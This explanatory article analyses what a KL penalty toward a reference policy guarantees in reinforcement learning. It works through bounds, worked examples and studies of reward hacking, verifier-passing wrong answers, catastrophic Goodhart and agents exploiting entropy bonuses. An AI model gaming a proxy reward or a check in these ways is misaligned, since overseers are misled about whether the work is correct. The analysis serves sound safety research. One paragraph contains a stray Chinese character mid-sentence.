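# What a KL penalty secures when the reference policy is not human-like

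## What is a KL penalty, and what is a reference policy?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and learns to repeat what scored well. A KL penalty is an amount that designers subtract from the score when the system's behaviour departs from the reference policy, a pattern of behaviour they chose beforehand. Some papers call the reference policy the anchor, the base policy or the prior. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, the name of a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is best known from chatbot training, where the reference policy usually comes from imitating people and the penalty is often credited with keeping the trained model safe.

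A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A whole reply can also be treated as a single action, which shortens the mathematics. The reward is the score that training tries to increase. Designers can rarely express what they want as a formula, so they optimise a proxy reward, which only approximates the true one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a second model, called the reward model, that developers train to predict which of several replies a person would prefer.

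Proxies can miss their target in ordinary ways. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts against a reward model of this kind. The trained model copied whole sentences 98% of the time for the articles and 71% for the posts, and the paid labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries by wide margins. The team concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality it had in mind, since copying is very easy to check. This was a mild case because the copied sentences were at least mostly accurate. In the bad case, called reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls below the reference policy's.

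### The objective and its solution

Write π for the policy in training and π0 for the reference policy. The KL divergence between them is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π0(x) ),

the average log-ratio between the probabilities the two policies give to what π does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy identical to the reference scores zero. One that always takes an action to which the reference gives a 1% chance scores log 100, about 4.6 nats, and if the reference never takes the action at all, the divergence is infinite. The measure is lopsided. It charges heavily for doing what the reference rarely does, and comparatively little for giving up something the reference does often.

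Training with the penalty means looking for the policy that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where E[r] is the average reward under π and β is a price, in units of reward per nat. One can fold the price into the reward itself, so that action x earns r(x) + β(log π0(x) − log π(x)). In language-model training, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, developers usually charge this log-ratio token by token, while the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the reply.

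The problem has an exact solution:

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β( log π*(x) − log π0(x) + log Z ). Put that into the objective and the log π0 terms cancel, leaving β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on π. The second is a divergence, so it costs something unless π equals π*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after pretraining, sets out the same steps.

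So the best policy's probability for each action is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. An action with probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero, however large its reward. Two actions that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The reference policy π0 is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, with β controlling how much it counts, and the trained model π* is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, a failure they call distribution collapse, and language models trained that way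 do become repetitive and less fluent. They credit the penalty with preventing this by顺preserving the fluency and variety that π0 already has.

Korbak and colleagues also hold that collapse would be bad even if the reward were perfect, because nobody wants a language model that can write only one sentence. That seems right for a text generator but much less so for an agent acting in the world, which should often just take the best action. Apart from help with exploration and stability during training, the case for penalizing such an agent has to rest on the reward being wrong. The Bayesian reading gives no protection against reward errors, because the update treats this false evidence like any other evidence. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and say it gives limited guidance on settings such as β.

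### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy takes action A with probability 0.90, B with 0.09 and C with 0.01. Their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and β is 0.25.

| Action | Reference π0 | Reward r | exp(r/β) | π0 · exp(r/β) | New policy π* | Contribution to KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.426 | −0.319 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.315 | 0.395 |
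| C | 0.01 | 1 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.259 | 0.841 |
| Total | 1 | | | Z = 2.111 | 1 | 0.917 |

The new probabilities are about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.92 nats. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds of C against A were 1 to 90, the evidence favours C by a factor of 54.6, and the posterior odds are about 0.6 to 1.

Average reward rises from 0.055 to 0.416. The penalty subtracts 0.25 × 0.917, or 0.229, for a net score of 0.187. Always choosing C would earn the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 4.6 nats. Its net score would be −0.15, which is worse than keeping the reference policy unchanged. The result depends a good deal on β. At β = 1 the policy barely changes and chooses C 3% of the time, while at β = 0.1 it chooses C 94% of the time.

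C, the highest-scoring action, is now 26 times as likely as it was, although it still gets only a quarter of the probability. If its reward of 1 is a mistake in the proxy, the policy has become much more likely to take a bad action, even though training worked correctly and found the exact optimum of the penalised objective.

### How the penalty entered language-model training

The objective is older than language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work in optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to networks already trained on data. They trained a network to predict the next note in a melody and froze a copy as the reference policy. They then rewarded a second network for following rules of music theory and penalized it for departing from the frozen copy. They used the same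 method on strings of symbols that encode molecules. They distrusted the reward because hand-written rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, and the rest is in the data.

Two of the methods they adapted had used quite different reference policies. One penalized departures from a uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability, and the other penalized departures from the learner's own policy one iteration earlier. Neither reference policy had anything to do with people, and the molecules didn't really either.

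Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used it to encourage variety and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, where people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. For summarising, they fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03. For the style tasks, they instead fixed the divergence at 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, using a controller that adjusted β by at most 2% at a time. At 10 nats, the trained model's 24-token continuations were, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times more probable under the new policy than under the old.

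Practitioners have since moved towards a small fixed coefficient or none. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still penalise divergence from a reference policy. But in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course, Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term when the reward comes from checking an answer, as in mathematics or programming. Lambert attributes this to checkable rewards being much harder to over-optimise than reward models.

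The developers' reports support this, though their practices vary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives a KL coefficient of 0.001. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL term but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026) reports removing the term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the recent Kimi models from Moonshot AI use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's own group, training agents to work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and settled on β = 0.

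*GUI-Libra* (2026), by contrast, found that the penalty helped when training agents to operate graphical interfaces. A coefficient of only 0.005 made training more stable, and agents trained without it lost much of the variety in their actions. Still, all these decisions about the penalty were based on speed of learning, stability and final score. Some frontier models have been trained without the penalty, which matters to anyone who trusts it to keep such models safe.

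### Human-like reference policies, and the other kinds

The usual reference policy in RLHF is the model just before reinforcement learning, after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example replies). This model is human-like because pretraining teaches it to predict text that people wrote. Pretraining is therefore a very large-scale form of behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to predict a demonstrator's recorded actions. Human-like here means only that the policy gives actions roughly the probabilities that people would give them in the same situation. Such a policy is not necessarily good or safe, since people also write lies and bad code, and a policy that imitates them can fail in ways that people don't.

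Human-likeness comes in degrees, and current models have less of it than GPT-2 had. *GLM-5* describes fine-tuning data that its developers improved using expert models trained by reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the team replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. From the first replacement on, the penalty tied the model to a policy that reinforcement learning had already altered, and no term penalised the total distance from the pretrained model. The last training stage in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no reward and only minimises the KL divergence from more than ten specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning.

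So reference policies that are not human-like are already in use. They come in three main kinds:

- a random policy, which gives all actions equal probability or whatever probabilities an untrained network happens to produce;
- a policy trained by reinforcement learning, whose habits reflect an earlier reward;
- a policy trained by self-play, in which an agent's partners or opponents are copies of itself, so that it may become very skilled without ever meeting a human move.

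These definitions matter most for a from-scratch agent, one that starts from random parameters and learns from reward without first imitating people. Such an agent has no human-like model to stay close to. The experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) include this kind of training. They have no separate reference model, so they penalize the policy for moving away from a recent snapshot of itself. Without this penalty, the comparison algorithm collapsed when rewards were sparse. The penalty keeps learning steady, but it does not hold the agent to any standard of conduct from outside its own training.

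This suggests the testable claim that any safety a KL penalty provides comes from the reference policy. Existing bounds on the probability of harm also depend on the reference policy's own probability of causing it. Suppose action C in the three-action example is an exploit, meaning that it scores well on the proxy but is harmful. If we keep the same rewards and β = 0.25 but use a random reference policy that gives each action a probability of one third, the optimal policy takes C 87% of the time instead of 26%. Yet its divergence from the reference is smaller than before, 0.66 nats instead of 0.92. If the original reference policy had instead taken C one time in a million, with the rest of C's probability moved to A, the optimal policy would take C about once in 29,000.

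An example with three invented actions proves nothing about real systems. The claim would be weaker if a penalty towards a random or self-play policy prevented reward hacking in practice, for example by slowing the learner down enough that it never exploited the errors in the proxy.

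## What does the penalty guarantee, and on what does the guarantee depend?

A KL penalty can limit the trained policy's probability of causing harm, but that limit can be far above the reference policy's own probability, especially for rare events.

### The odds of harmful against useful behaviour

Take a harmful action h and a useful action u, and divide the formula for π*(h) by the formula for π*(u). The constant Z cancels, which leaves

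π*(h) / π*(u) = π0(h) / π0(u) · exp( (r(h) − r(u)) / β ).

So the trained policy's odds of harm are the reference policy's odds times a factor that depends only on the reward difference and β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the logarithm of this identity to explain why trained models lose variety. They also derive the reward difference at which two outputs become equally likely:

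r(h) − r(u) = β · log( π0(u) / π0(h) ).

With β = 0.1 and reference odds of one to a million, the harmful action needs about 1.38 more reward than the useful one to become equally likely. With even reference odds it needs no extra reward, and the slightest error in its favour makes it more likely than the useful action. The table gives the extra reward the harmful action needs in other cases.

| Reference odds of harm | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
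|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 100 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.0046 |
| 1 to a million | 13.8 | 1.38 | 0.014 |
| 1 to a trillion | 27.6 | 2.76 | 0.028 |

The margin grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so trillion-to-one odds give only twice the protection of million-to-one odds. It is also proportional to β. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a margin of 1.38 means that harmful behavior can never become as likely as harmless behavior, but a small error in the proxy can overcome a margin of 0.014. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used coefficient. At that value, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one about 10^43 times more probable.

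*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models (the usual kind of image generator), connects the same identity to reward hacking. If two samples are equally likely under the reference policy but the proxy reward is higher for the worse one, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often.

Harm can usually result from many possible actions. The optimal policy's odds of choosing from one group of actions over another equal the reference policy's odds times the ratio of the groups' average values of exp(r/β), averaged under the reference policy. The exponential makes the highest-scoring actions dominate each average, so a single exploit with a large proxy reward can contribute more than a thousand harmful actions with low rewards.

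### How likely can a rare event become?

The odds identity holds only at the exact optimum, and training stops somewhere else. Often developers know only the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that keeping this divergence small will ensure that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy stay very unlikely.

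How far that is true depends on a bound for a single event. Let the event be any set of actions, with probability p under the reference policy and q under the new one. The KL divergence splits into two parts. One is the divergence over whether the event happens, and the other is the average divergence over what the policy does once that is settled. The second part cannot be negative, so

q · log(q/p) + (1−q) · log( (1−q)/(1−p) ) ≤ KL(π‖π0).

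Solving for the largest q that satisfies this gives:

| KL divergence (nats) | p = 0.000001 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0082 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |

At 1 nat, a one-in-a-million event can become almost a one-in-ten event. The reference policy still matters, since q can reach 0.69 when p is 0.1, but a 100,000-fold difference in p leads to only about a sevenfold difference in q. Raising a rare event's probability from p to q adds roughly q · log(q/p) to the divergence. The event's rarity enters only through the logarithm, which is weighted by q, the fraction of cases in which the policy brings the event about. To hold a one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand, designers would have to cap the divergence at about 0.006 nats. Ziegler and colleagues ran their style tasks at 6 and 10 nats,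 where such an event could reach probabilities of 0.48 and 0.76. At 13.8 nats, the policy can cause the event every time.

This bound is the tightest that the divergence alone can give. If a policy multiplies the probability of everything inside the event by q/p, and of everything outside it by (1−q)/(1−p), its divergence equals the left-hand side. This is a worst case, in which all the divergence comes from making the harmful event more likely. A policy could instead use its nat of divergence to write better summaries and leave the rare event as rare as before. The proxy reward determines which happens.

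The bound also depends on the total divergence over everything the policy does. As Cohen and colleagues point out, for a model that acts one step at a time, the lifetime divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A policy that diverges by only 0.01 nats per token accumulates 10 nats over a thousand tokens, so a small per-token figure doesn't ensure a small total. A KL budget for a whole episode or lifetime limits the total directly.

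### Bounded rewards and quantilizers

A much tighter limit is available when the reward has a floor and a ceiling. The constant Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), so it cannot be smaller than exp(r_min/β). Hence, for every action,

π*(x) / π0(x) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min) / β ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can make a behavior at most about 55 times as likely as the reference policy does at β = 0.25, and 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. In the earlier example with β = 0.25, the reference policy took the exploit one time in a million and the optimal policy took it about 35 times as often, which is within the limit. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of at most 0.022. At β = 0.01, the limit is about 10^43, which is too large to rule out anything of practical interest.

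The event bound is far looser here. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy does, so its divergence is at most its gain in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that maximum is 10 nats, at which the event bound allows a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.022 under the amplification limit. But the amplification limit applies only to the exact optimum, and a trained network may be some way from it. It also doesn't constrain harm that is already common. If the reference policy causes harm a tenth of the time, causing harm every time would be only a tenfold increase, well within the limit of 22,000.

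A quantilizer is designed to limit how much it can raise the probability of any action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the results. The agent ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top 10%, for example, as measured by probability under a base distribution, and samples from those in proportion to their base probabilities. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms the designers never thought of. Keeping the top 1% gives a factor of 100. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility.

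A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of its base distribution has a KL divergence of log 10, about 2.3 nats, from that distribution, and it cannot raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event above one in 100,000. A policy under a KL cap of 2.3 nats can raise the same event's probability to about 0.20, which is 20,000 times the quantilizer's limit. This is possible because the KL cap limits only the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while the quantilizer limits the largest ratio.

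Quantilizers depend just as much on the base distribution, though. A tenfold increase in harm is tolerable if the harm under the base distribution is small, but may not be if it is already large, and MIRI warns that the method depends strongly on how designers specify the distribution. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that a tenfold increase at each of six successive decisions can compound to a millionfold increase overall.

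The post *when to use quantilization* describes which assumptions about errors in the utility function justify the method. If unmodelled effects can only be losses, quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. If losses have a limit but gains do not, the agent might as well choose the action with the highest stated utility. If unmodelled effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the base distribution exactly guarantees any minimum, because even a slight departure from it could lose rare, enormous benefits that had been offsetting rare, enormous harms.

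### When the reference probability is zero

A KL penalty gives absolute protection only against actions that the reference policy never takes. If the trained policy takes such an action, the divergence becomes infinite, so no finite reward can offset the penalty for any positive β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof of the converse, that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy. The proof is meant to show that the penalty preserves variety, but it applies equally to actions that nobody wants. A uniform policy gives every action some probability, and strictly speaking so does a language model, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. To prohibit actions completely, someone has to identify them and remove them from the reference policy by hand.

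An approximation can also destroy the protection. Suppose a human operator never presses a certain button, and a model trained to imitate the operator gives pressing it a probability of one in a thousand. The operator's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. If this model is the reference, a policy identical to it has zero divergence from the reference but infinite divergence from the operator. Cohen and colleagues prove that the divergence from the operator can be infinite however small the other two divergences are. They also prove a stronger theorem about ideal Bayesian imitators in unfamiliar situations.

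The guarantee also depends on the order of the two policies in the divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a penalty on the forward divergence, KL(π0‖π), which penalizes the new policy for giving low probability to actions the reference takes. They find that the best policy under this penalty can put probability on actions the reference never takes, provided those actions earn the highest reward. They add that some training methods, including GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, may have estimated the forward divergence when their developers meant to use the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π0).

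### Verifier errors: closeness without direction

Rewards from an automated check are bounded, usually at 0 for a failure and 1 for a pass, so the amplification limit applies to them. But a wrong answer that passes the check earns as much as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call such an answer a hack and analyse the problem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

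The paper shows that if a policy starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient of the penalised objective, its KL divergence from the reference never exceeds (1 − a)/β, where a is the share of the reference policy's answers that pass. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the probability of hacking differs from the reference policy's by at most √(KL/2). Both steps are correct, but the resulting guarantee is weak. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1, the divergence must be at most 0.02 nats. If 60% of the reference policy's answers pass, this requires β to be at least 20, which leaves almost no room for learning when the largest possible reward is 1. At β = 0.1, the bound on the change is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

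More importantly, the bound allows hacking to rise or fall by the same amount from the reference policy's rate. The odds identity is more precise. Hacks and correct answers earn equal reward, so the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy does for that prompt, whatever β is. If half of the reference policy's passing answers to a prompt are hacks, half of the optimal policy's will be too.

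Moya and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in general from the training record alone. Suppose every accepted answer were relabelled, so that hacks counted as correct and correct answers as hacks. The check would give the same rewards, so training would produce the same record, and any controller that relies only on the record would make the same update. An update that reduces hacks under one labelling therefore reduces correct answers under the other. The result applies to a KL penalty because the penalty uses only the policy and the reference. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, but a penalty may still work well on a particular task, where some labellings are absurd.

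Their experiments show how much the starting policy can matter. They simulated one-step decision problems without any penalty and varied the initial share of hacks among the accepted answers. When that share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint was a hack. The model started from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed, but 2.2% were correct.

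An exact optimum of the penalised objective would have kept hacks and correct answers in their starting proportions on each prompt, which is much better than 2.2%. Staying close to the reference policy can therefore help when the learning process favours hacks, but it cannot improve on the reference policy's proportions. In the same experiment, a correction based on true correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%, but that requires someone to check the answers properly.

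### Catastrophic Goodhart

Learned reward models have no built-in upper or lower limit, and the penalty can fail for them in a different way. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error is extreme under the reference policy. A reward distribution is light-tailed if the probability of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as some exponential in t, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, as with financial returns. They prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

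For a high threshold t, the construction raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because c/t times t is c. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most (c/t) times the logarithm of one over the reference probability of such a score. Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

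For example, suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and take c = 10. With t = 10,000, the new policy scores above t one time in a thousand and gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the reference policy. With t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t) of scoring above t, the same construction would require about 10 nats at either threshold, and no policy could gain 10 with less than 7.6 nats.

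In the first of these cases, the new policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly move, so practically all the gain is error. The optimisation achieves nothing, but the penalty keeps the agent about as good as the reference policy, so this is not reward hacking in the sense of doing much worse than the reference. The theorem also holds with the sign reversed. If the harm done under the reference policy is heavy-tailed, with very rare and enormous disasters, then policies at a tiny divergence from it can have an enormous expected harm.

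Whether training finds such policies depends on how it proceeds, because with a heavy-tailed reward Z is infinite and the penalised objective has no best policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty both the reward and the divergence would probably grow, possibly with real gains. They are more pessimistic about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their style tasks. In those setups, the policy can always raise its average reward by making its rare exploits more extreme. Once those exploits supply most of the reward, the policy loses less by giving worse ordinary answers than by exploiting less often.

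Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say that real reward models seem to violate it. They give an example in which the error is large for middling answers and absent for very good or very bad ones. Optimising strongly for the proxy then selects middling answers that the error happens to overrate, and the average true reward returns to its starting value. They suggest that dependence of this general kind may explain why earlier experiments found that true performance fell under strong optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear light-tailed.

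One remedy is to clip the reward. That works for many tasks, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses. Another is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, analyse a penalty based on the Rényi divergence of order α,

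D_α = 1/(α−1) · log Σ π0(x) · ( π(x)/π0(x) )^α.

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. As α grows, the largest ratios count for more, and in the limit the divergence is the logarithm of the single largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer limits. Order 2 is already much stricter than KL. At 1 nat, it limits an event that is one-in-a-million under the reference policy to a probability of about 0.0013, while KL allows about 0.095. The order-2 divergence is also a simple function of the χ² divergence, another proposed replacement for KL. For a class of heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues prove that capping the Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite. In experiments where they deliberately made the reward heavy-tailed or attacked it with chosen tokens, higher-order penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did.

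Even when the proxy reward stays finite, the true reward may not improve. Kwa and colleagues also consider a process that keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is in effect a quantilizer. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward again falls back to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. A stricter divergence limits the damage, but the agent still ends up only about as good as its reference policy.

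There is not much evidence on whether real reward models have heavy tails. A model that scores texts of limited length has a highest possible score, so the practical question is whether its scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha, both small by 2026 standards. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that produced their best sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the chatbot Llama 2 by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. That gain is very small for so much divergence, so they found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

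The results on random samples varied with the policy that produced them. Starling's scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, on 16,000 texts written by Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. The evidence was ambiguous on 30,000 sequences of uniformly random tokens, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail while another test was consistent with a light one. The Pythia model's scores looked normal even on random tokens. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama result, since a chatbot is a more reasonable base policy than one that picks tokens at random.

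## What does a random reference policy secure?

The simplest reference policy picks every action with equal probability, and even an agent trained from scratch can use it. A KL penalty towards this policy keeps the agent's actions varied, which has its uses. But the penalty doesn't favour useful plans over harmful ones, because the random policy doesn't distinguish between them.

### The penalty becomes an entropy bonus

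The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(x) · log π(x), measures how evenly it spreads its choices. It is zero for a policy that always does the same thing, and log|A| for a uniform policy over |A| actions. Putting the uniform probability 1/|A| into the formula for KL divergence gives

KL(π‖uniform) = log|A| − H(π).

Over an episode of T steps, the divergence is T · log|A| − H, where H is now the expected sum of the policy's entropies at each step. The first term is the same for every policy, so subtracting β times the divergence has the same effect as adding β times the entropy. Training with this entropy bonus is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which *Advantage Matching* (2026) treats as the special case of KL-penalised learning with a uniform reference policy.

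A robot that chooses among 4 moves at each of 20 steps has 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible plans. The random policy gives each plan the same probability, so every deterministic plan has a KL divergence of 20 · log 4, about 27.7 nats, from that policy, whether it delivers medicine or destroys it.

Suppose that delivering the medicine takes one exact plan, which earns a reward of 1, and every other plan earns 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy follows that plan about once in 50 million episodes. At β = 0.03, it follows it 99.6% of the time. The figures are the same if the rewarded plan destroys the medicine instead. A strong enough penalty prevents the destruction, but only by leaving the robot too random to carry out any precise plan. If the proxy gives delivery a reward of 1 and destruction 1.1, then at β = 0.03 destruction is 28 times as likely as delivery. If the reference policy made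 destruction a million times less likely than delivery, the proxy's reward for destruction would have to exceed its reward for delivery by 0.41 before the two became equally likely at the same β.

The same algebra shows what other reference policies add. For any π0,

−β · KL(π‖π0) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π0(x)],

with the average taken under π. So every KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus an extra reward for doing what the reference policy often does. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, makes the same point from the other side: assuming a uniform prior over actions loses no generality, because designers can fold any other prior into the reward. With a uniform reference the extra reward is the same for every action, so it has no effect on the agent's choices.

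In the earlier three-action example, where A, B and C earn 0, 0.5 and 1 and β is 0.25, the original reference policy in effect lowers A's reward from 0 to −0.03, B's from 0.5 to −0.10 and C's from 1 to −0.15. A uniform reference lowers all three rewards by 0.27.

| | Original reference | Uniform reference |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of C before training | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Probability of C after training | 0.26 | 0.87 |
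| Cost of always choosing A (nats) | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Cost of always choosing C (nats) | 4.61 | 1.10 |
| True reward before training, if C is worthless | 0.045 | 0.167 |
| True reward after training, if C is worthless | 0.158 | 0.059 |

The last two rows assume that the proxy is wrong about C and right about the rest. Training against the uniform reference then lowers the true reward below that of the reference policy, which is reward hacking, while training against the original reference raises it. If C is actually harmful, with a true reward of −1, both trained policies have a lower true reward than their references. The policy trained against the uniform reference gets −0.81, and the one trained against the original gets −0.10.

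### An entropy bonus can pay an agent to dawdle

T · log|A| is constant only if every episode has the same number of steps. If the agent can affect when an episode ends, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus give different incentives. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows this with a chain of five positions, where the agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 per step and finishes when it reaches the right end. The agent was trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm. With an entropy weight of 0.2, random behaviour earns a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains 0.09 for each step it delays finishing. With the weight fixed, the agent made hardly any progress.

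A true KL penalty towards the uniform policy would avoid this problem. It neither penalises nor rewards random behaviour, so each step would still reduce the total reward by 0.05.

Yu and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated two-legged walker. At one stage of training, the robot did the splits and stayed there, so it didn't fall and kept collecting the bonus until time ran out. The agent was exploiting the regulariser itself, with no error in the task reward. Their remedies were to shift the bonus so that it averaged zero, or to leave it out when estimating the long-run value of actions.

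### Plans and outcomes

A uniform policy makes all plans equally likely, but it doesn't do the same for outcomes, because the environment determines how many plans lead to each one. Thousands of plans may lead to one outcome and only a single plan to another.

In the five-position chain, for example, the agent's action is a number between −1 and 1. Any number below 0.8 moves it left, and the rest move it right. An agent that picks numbers uniformly therefore goes left 90% of the time and has only about a 0.5% chance of reaching the right-hand end within the 50 steps allowed. If the designers had divided the range evenly between left and right, the chance would be about 94%. If reaching the right-hand end broke a machine, the same uniform policy would make the breakage either rare or very likely, depending on how the designers had assigned numbers to moves.

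Apart from differences in reward, the penalty preserves only how often the reference policy produces each outcome. Random typing will hardly ever complete a fraudulent bank transfer, so a penalty towards random typing makes such a transfer less likely than more common outcomes with the same reward, but it makes an honest transfer just as unlikely. A robot arm moving at random among glassware will soon break some, so a penalty towards random movement starts from a policy that routinely does damage. The outcomes that random behaviour rarely achieves are mostly those that take many correct steps in a row, and useful outcomes require this at least as often as harmful ones.

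### An untrained network is not a uniform policy

Designers could also use a frozen network with random parameters as the reference policy. This can differ from choosing actions uniformly at random, because an untrained network can give some actions much higher probability than others.

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences to untrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and recorded which token each network ranked first. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an unbiased network would rank any given token first about 0.002% of the time. In a GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters, one token ranked first for 10.2% of sequences of length 1,024. A different random seed changed which token ranked first most often. The effect was much weaker in a small network modelled on LLaMA-2, where the most common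 top-ranked token came first for less than 0.1% of sequences.

Classifiers can behave similarly. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, prove that some untrained networks assign every input to the same class, depending on choices such as the activation function, depth and data preprocessing.

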